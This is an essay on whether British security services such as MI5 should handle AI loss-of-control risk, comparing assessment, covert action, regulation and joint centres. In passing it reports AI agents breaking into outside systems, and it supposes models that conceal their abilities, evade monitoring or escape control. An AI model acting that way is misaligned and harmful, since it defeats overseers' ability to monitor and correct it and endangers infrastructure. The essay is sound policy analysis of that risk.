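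Ministers could also reinterpret the Act in public. The Home Secretary could tell the Commons that the government considers loss of control a matter of national security even when nobody intends it, and publish terms of reference for AITAC that include it. MPs could question the statement but not amend it. Before an MI5 officer telephoned, the developer in London would at least know the service's grounds for claiming an interest in its model.

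## Arguments for and against making AI itself a matter for security services

If ministers added loss of control to MI5's work, by either route, they would still have to decide what the service should do about it. MI5 could *assess* the risk, by gathering information and telling ministers how serious it is. Or it could covertly *investigate and disrupt*, by recruiting informers inside AI laboratories, copying records from their computers and, as a last resort, disabling a model. Covert action is a much larger step, and several common objections apply only to it.

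### The case for extension

No official appears to have set out the whole argument for extending security services' work to AI itself, but intelligence chiefs, judges and AI developers have each supplied parts of it. It runs as follows:

1. The state must protect its people from grave harm, whatever the source.
2. Advanced AI could cause such harm without anyone intending it.
3. Security services have abilities that other bodies lack: secret collection, vetted staff, experience of deception and round-the-clock operations.
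4. Security services should therefore share the task of protecting people from AI.

The first premise is old. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that rulers hold power to secure "the safety of the people", and Lord Hoffmann included the people in his definition of national security. European human rights law makes protecting their lives a duty. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby houses, killing 39 people. The explosion was an accident, but experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. If British officials received a similar warning about a model that could cut off power to hospitals, they could hardly excuse inaction by saying that no terrorist was involved.

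But the court expected Turkey to license, supervise and inspect dangerous sites, and did not suggest that it should have spied on the people who ran the tip. The duty belongs to the state as a whole, which also has inspectors and fire brigades. A supporter of extension can accept this, because the first premise is only that somebody must act, and the choice of MI5 depends on the third premise.

McCallum accepts the second premise cautiously, saying it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lists losing control of AI systems among the technology's serious risks, alongside cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the product he is warning about. In Doha, Metreweli went further and called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, "imminent" (ABC News,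 *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026).

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that familiar kinds of engineering and oversight can keep people in charge. They also think drastic measures against a speculative superintelligence would themselves be dangerous, because such measures would concentrate power in a few hands. If they are right, MI5 would be preparing for a danger that engineers and regulators can handle.

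The break-ins of summer 2026 count against Narayanan and Kapoor, though less than one might expect. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly because people had neglected basic security, a failure that the ordinary precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are meant to prevent. Neither side can show that the chance of a catastrophe is negligible or that it is high. This uncertainty is a good reason to study the danger, since study costs little and ministers can stop it at any time, but a much weaker reason to hack into a laboratory.

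### What security services can do that others cannot

Metreweli said that MI6's contacts with AI laboratories and its place in debates about safety gave it an "unusual and privileged view" of the technology. That is not enough to support the third premise, because other bodies also have contacts with laboratories, including AISI, which tests models before release.

Secret collection is most useful when the developer is abroad and unwilling to talk. No British regulator can demand the safety records of a laboratory in Beijing, but MI6 might recruit someone who has read them. The advantage is smaller at home, where a regulator with legal powers could openly ask a London company for its records and fine it for refusing. The company could still hand over false records, though, and an informer on the staff might be the only person able to expose the deception.

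Vetted staff are easier to find outside the security services. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is not an intelligence agency, employs inspectors with security clearance to check whether power stations could withstand an attack. AISI could likewise get security clearance for more of its scientists.

Counter-intelligence officers' experience of deception would be only partly useful for AI. Their habit of suspicion would help, but much of their skill depends on understanding human motives such as money, resentment, vanity and fear, which do not explain why a model hides its abilities. Even an experienced officer would need a machine-learning researcher to tell her whether a model's false answer was concealment or a mistake.

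Round-the-clock operations would have made a practical difference in Australia, where OpenAI's overnight email about the Medicare breach went unread until the next afternoon. But other services, such as coastguards, also operate at night. Ministers could set up a similar desk in any department, although using an existing one would be quicker.

The premise is therefore strong for hostile foreign developers and companies that lie, but fairly weak for a British company that co-operates. It supports lending MI5's skills to other bodies better than it supports giving MI5 the lead. Usefulness alone doesn't justify giving MI5 the lead, just as the army's usefulness in a flood doesn't justify having it run the water companies.

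### Secrecy and the theory of securitisation

*Securitisation* means treating an issue as a matter of survival, and so justifying exceptional measures and secrecy. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which examines how an issue comes to count as a security matter, whether or not the danger is real. In their account, someone with authority declares that something that must survive (the *referent object*) faces an existential threat. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can break rules that would otherwise apply. A government might, for example, keep its reasons secret or spend money without the usual debate.

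Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde placed issues on a scale, from those that never reach public debate, through those handled by ordinary politics, to those treated as emergencies beyond politics. They regarded treating an issue as an emergency as "a failure to deal with issues as normal politics" and generally preferred to bring issues back into open debate. Voters, workers and companies reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept from AI and who should bear it. If ministers treated that question as a matter of survival, they could settle it among a few officials.

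McCallum's speeches fit the theory only loosely. He used some of its language when he called AI an "actor" that might out-think people, but he asked for no exceptional powers and said in 2025 that he did not want to spread alarm. Lord Fairfax came closer to it by speaking of human extinction and asking for the risk to be made a global priority. Parliament has not accepted any claim that would let MI5 break ordinary rules to deal with AI.

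The political scientist Didier Bigo argued in work on migration in the early 2000s that security professionals do more to turn an issue into a security matter through routine work, such as building databases and writing risk profiles, than politicians do by declaring emergencies. AITAC fits his account better, since its assessments can stay secret without anyone declaring an emergency. If it concluded that a model was safe enough for hospitals, patients could not read the reasons, because information from MI5 is exempt from freedom of information law.

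Readers who distrust the agencies may then reject even their sound warnings. *Spook season with McCallum*, a Morning Star editorial from October 2024 on his claims about Russia and Iran, complained that the evidence was "of course, too sensitive to share" and recalled the false intelligence on Iraq. A warning about AI would meet the same response, even though outside scientists could check much of the evidence if it were not kept secret.

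There are two good replies to the objection about secrecy. Some of the evidence ought to be secret, such as a test showing exactly how a model helped somebody to grow a pathogen. And AI development already happens mostly out of public view. MPs cannot see an alarming result that a company keeps to itself, but if the result reaches AITAC, the Intelligence and Security Committee at least has a claim to examine how AITAC assessed it. Secrecy is therefore a serious objection to assessment only where AITAC takes over work that AISI would have published, and AITAC could meet much of that objection by publishing a version of each assessment, as the NCSC does with its forecasts. Secrecy is a much more serious objection to covert investigation, which has to be secret to work.

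### Floyd's criteria for a justified emergency

Rita Floyd, a political theorist at the University of Birmingham, thinks securitisation is sometimes justified. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she adapts just war theory, which sets conditions for starting, fighting and ending a war, to other emergency measures. Her conditions can be tested on a hypothetical emergency power for MI5 to disable any model it believes is escaping human control.

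- **Just cause.** The threat must be existential and real, with a sufficiently high probability, and a sincere belief in it isn't enough. Floyd includes dangers that people cause without meaning to, so the argument from intent gets no help from her. But a general fear of future systems would probably fail this condition, because experts disagree so widely about the probability. An agent that was already shutting down the power grid would have a much better chance of meeting it.
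- **A referent object worth defending.** It must serve basic human needs. The lives of the population qualify easily, but Britain's commercial lead in AI does not.
- **Right intention.** Whoever declares the emergency must sincerely aim to remove the threat. A minister who used the power to punish an awkward company would fail.
- **Proportionality.** The expected good must exceed the expected harm, including harm to people who depend on the model.
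- **A better chance of success than the alternatives.** Britain has not yet tried giving a regulator the power to order a shutdown, and a developer would usually obey a request to switch off a system attacking the grid. The proposal is weakest here.

Floyd adds conditions on how officials behave once an emergency has begun. Officials should address only the threat, do as little harm as they can and respect basic rights. They must also stop when the threat has passed, so a law that gave MI5 this power should include an expiry date.

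A standing power to disable models would therefore fail her test at present, but a single shutdown during an attack might pass it if the developer refused to act. Floyd later argued in *The Duty to Secure* (2024) that states are sometimes obliged to take emergency measures, which supports the first premise of the case for extension. Her conditions do not prevent ordinary assessment, since writing a report for ministers breaks no rules.

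### Remits that grow

Agencies have reasons to welcome new tasks whether or not their involvement is needed. Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for twenty years, writes that one of the service's main missions is to survive "in a cutthroat public spending environment". AI is a promising way for such an agency to justify its budget, because ministers worry about it and few can judge how much work it requires.

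Powers can spread in the same way. Parliament passed the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act in 2000 to regulate covert surveillance, and ministers spoke mostly of terrorists and serious criminals. In 2008 Poole Borough Council used it to follow a family for three weeks to check whether they lived in a popular school's catchment area. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled two years later that the surveillance was unlawful, and Parliament then required councils to get a magistrate's approval. A security service's remit over AI could widen similarly, from systems that might cause a city-wide blackout to a start-up whose chatbot embarrasses a minister.

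MI5's history is more mixed. It has almost entirely stopped working on subversion and serious crime, although both functions remain in the 1989 Act. If an AI function expired after three years unless Parliament renewed it, MPs would have to consider whether MI5 still needed it. The objection also applies to assessment, but less strongly, because an unnecessary assessment centre mostly wastes money, while an unnecessary power to recruit informers can ruin somebody's life.

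### Less attention for terrorists and hostile states

MI5 already has a heavy workload. According to Reuters, McCallum said that more than fifty people had been arrested in Britain over operations connected to Iran, many of them aimed at Jewish communities, and warned that Iran now wanted to target military sites. He called Russia "aggressor number one". Officers assigned to study an AI laboratory's test results would have less time for these threats, and the public would want an explanation if a plot succeeded.

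How many staff MI5 would need depends on which job it takes on. If AITAC had fifty staff and all of them came from MI5, they would make up about 1 per cent of the 5,400 people the service employed in 2023. AISI and other partners supply some of the experts, so the number from MI5 should be lower. Investigations need far more people. Following one suspect day and night can take dozens of officers, and investigating an AI company would also require people who understand both covert work and machine learning. Such people must be very scarce.

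Extra money would help only slowly, because new officers need vetting and training. Diverting officers from other work is a modest drawback of assessing AI risks, and managers can control it. It is a strong objection to investigating AI cases, at least until a case is serious enough to compete with an Iranian plot for officers.

### Agencies with a stake in AI

Metreweli told an audience in Doha that MI6 was an early adopter of AI, ABC News reports, and MI5 uses it to search images and messages. If an agency relied on one company's model for this work and its analysts then found signs that the model evades monitoring, an honest report might deprive their colleagues of their best tool. That could lead even analysts who aren't corrupt to give the model the benefit of the doubt.

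Signals intelligence agencies have faced a similar conflict over software flaws. They can report a flaw so that the manufacturer repairs it, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The American NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a tool to exploit it. The tool leaked and was used in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. An agency that found that a model was exceptionally good at penetrating foreign networks would be similarly tempted to keep the finding secret.

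An agency that believes Britain and its allies must stay ahead of China also has a conflict of interest, because it has a motive to play down dangers if addressing them would slow those countries. Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies in the United States, openly holds that belief.

Moving the work to a civil body doesn't remove the conflict of interest. AISI belongs to a department that also promotes the AI industry, and in February 2025 that department signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Separating the people who assess a model from the people who buy it helps more than choosing a different department. Somebody outside should also be able to see when the buyers' wishes overrode the assessors' warnings. GCHQ now publishes how it decides whether to disclose software flaws, and a comparable procedure for dangerous models would be useful.

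This objection applies to both kinds of work. If a conflict of interest led a service to soften an assessment, it could do as much damage as a badly chosen covert operation, because ministers would not know they needed to act.

### Harms outside the security frame

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, was deeply concerned that ministers had explicitly excluded bias from AISI's work when they renamed it. He thought a range of harms the government had promised to tackle might now go unaddressed.

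The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, used an automated system to help detect fraud in claims for advance payments of universal credit. The department's own analysis in 2024 found that the system picked out people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. A disabled claimant who waits weeks for money because of this has been harmed by AI, but the harm happens to people one at a time and no official would call it a threat to the nation.

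MI5 would be the wrong body to correct this, and equality and data protection regulators already have powers to do so. A defender of the security framing can fairly say that AITAC takes nothing away from those regulators. But ministers have limited time and money, and calling an issue "national security" is a good way to get both. Farah Pandith's criticism of McCallum's speech, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, is an example of the same difficulty within security policy, since she also thought he had said too little about how children become extremists.

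The complaint is about how ministers divide their attention. It would still apply if AISI led the work under its new name and MI5 had no role, so it is a weak argument for keeping MI5 out.

### National rivalry and shared danger

According to ABC News, Metreweli said in Doha that "No nation can make this exponential tech safe alone." If a Chinese AI agent escaped control, it could attack British hospitals, and British engineers might need advice from the company that built it. They would find it hard to ask for that advice through intelligence services, whose work includes stealing one another's secrets. A Chinese engineer who answered a question from MI6 about a safety test might be committing espionage under Chinese law.

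*MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Metreweli's answer includes crisis hotlines with China. Spying has helped rivals cooperate before. In their arms control agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, which chiefly meant spy satellites. Each side could accept limits on missiles because it could count the other's silos. AI is harder to check by satellite, because a photograph of a data centre can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or recommending films.

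Assessment can therefore support an agreement, if only by telling ministers whether the other side is keeping it. Disrupting AI projects abroad is a different role from assessing them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival powers would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country decisive superiority, first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. They thought fear of such attacks could deter everyone from reckless projects, and called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

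A peace that relied on the threat of attacking dangerous AI projects would be fragile, because nobody knows how to recognize a laboratory that is a month away from losing control of a system. During the Cold War, each side knew roughly what a missile launch looked like. A government that attacked an AI project too early would commit an act of aggression against a project that might have been harmless, and the victim would have no reason to believe that the attacker only wanted to prevent an accident.

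### How assessment can turn into investigation

The objections based on secrecy, diversion of effort, rivalry and Floyd's conditions are much weaker against assessment than against covert action. One option would therefore be to let AITAC assess AI and forbid MI5 to do anything more, but the boundary between assessment and further action might not hold.

Imagine that AITAC's analysts suspect a British developer of hiding a model's failures. AISI has tested the model with the company's consent and found nothing. The analysts report low confidence in their judgement because they haven't seen the company's internal records. A minister asks what would raise their confidence, and the analysts truthfully answer that MI5 could recruit one of the company's engineers as an informant. MI5 could end up investigating AI companies because of this sensible question, without anyone having decided that it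 should.

A rule could slow this down. For instance, ministers might let AITAC use secret intelligence that the agencies had already collected for another reason, but forbid them to collect more about a developer without evidence that someone was spying, committing a crime or deliberately deceiving the authorities. The agencies then couldn't gather intelligence on a company that was merely careless and kept quiet about it. A regulator with the power to demand the company's records would fill most of that gap, so AITAC would not need an informer.

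### Amodei's proposals and the Anthropic bill

The most discussed plans for such a regulator are American, and they came from a developer. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, the head of Anthropic proposed five elements for a law on the most advanced models:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
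2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test every such model for dangers including loss of control.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making a company wait before it used a much stronger model to build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

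Under the second element, the government could block a commercial release or a company's internal training. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that officials follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A company would know the rules and the reasons for a decision against it, unlike a company whose servers MI5 disabled under a warrant. The plan also tests whether the risk to the public is acceptable, regardless of intent.

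In October, Politico published an earlier, weaker draft of Anthropic's bill, which the company had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would have needed no licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety campaigners thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Other critics, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology firms dictate "acceptable body counts".

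The difference matters for loss of control because a model that conceals its abilities may be dangerous long before anyone can prove to a judge that a catastrophe is imminent. By then the only option left might be an emergency shutdown, which regulation is supposed to make unnecessary. In the November essay, Amodei dropped the requirement that a catastrophe be imminent and wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that companies that obey the new rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

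Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and fears it could be catastrophic, agrees on state laws and liability but finds even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) instead asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. From the opposite side, President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

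Amodei partly agrees with Karpf, since he writes that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution. A rule can be sound even when its author profits from it. Suspicion of self-interest is still reasonable, because large companies can afford embedded evaluators and licensed tests more easily than small ones. Legislators could address it by having people outside the industry write the details of the rules.

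Such a law would also be hard to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" to Amodei's appeal outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and say they will make AI a priority, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. A law must also be implemented after it passes, and a year after California passed its own, Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, was still examining the choices the state had to make in doing so.

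The House of Lords Library summarises proposals from the British Ada Lovelace Institute to require tests before release, make developers report to the authorities, and let regulators intervene when a model poses serious risks. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, would make cloud companies liable for escaped AI systems running on their hardware, which would give the companies a reason to develop ways of shutting those systems down. That would achieve openly some of what MI5 might otherwise attempt in secret. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but ministers had not published a bill when the Library wrote its briefing for the January 2026 debate.

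### Four ways to divide the work

The table compares four arrangements that Britain could adopt. The ratings are judgements from the evidence on each kind of body.

| Arrangement | Access | Expertise | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security service in the lead | Secret sources and warrants; companies may become guarded | Strong on people who hide, weak on models | Secret oversight by the committee, commissioner and tribunal | Fast to investigate; can't order a recall |
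| Technical institute in the lead, with intelligence support | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Strongest on models | Publishes research; MPs who oversee it can't routinely see secrets | Fast to test; can't make anyone act |
| Civil regulator with enforcement powers | Records and models by legal right, but mainly at home | Has to recruit it | Public rules, with appeals to the courts | Slow to create; then as fast as its emergency powers allow |
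| Joint centre | Whatever its partners bring | A mixture | Divided among the partners' overseers | Fast to advise; others must act |

The usual argument against using a regulator is that it would be too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the rules on the most capable models until August 2026. But that was the time needed to create the powers, and a regulator that already has them can act quickly. A food safety inspector can close a filthy kitchen the same afternoon under laws passed long ago.

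Suppose that late on a Saturday an AI agent from a British developer breaks into a water company, and nobody knows whether one of the developer's employees sent it. MI5's duty officers could start investigating at once. They would be the right people to find an employee who had sent it, but they could not make the developer withdraw the model from its other customers. AISI's scientists would probably be the first to understand the agent's behaviour, provided the developer gave them access. A regulator could order the developer to stop the model and hand over its records by Sunday morning, if Parliament had given it that power and it had staff on duty, but it might well miss an engineer who had deleted the incriminating records. A joint centre could present all of this to ministers, but they would still need someone to carry out their decision.

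None of the four options would handle that weekend well by itself, but ministers can combine them, as Britain already does for civil nuclear power. The regulator licenses sites, inspects them and can shut them down. The government uses intelligence to describe, in a classified document, the kinds of attacker a power station must be able to withstand. MI5 and the police look for anyone planning an attack. The same division for AI would leave assessment to AITAC, testing to AISI and orders to a regulator, and MI5 would investigate a developer only when there was evidence against a person. Britain has set up AITAC and AISI, but it has no regulator to give the orders.
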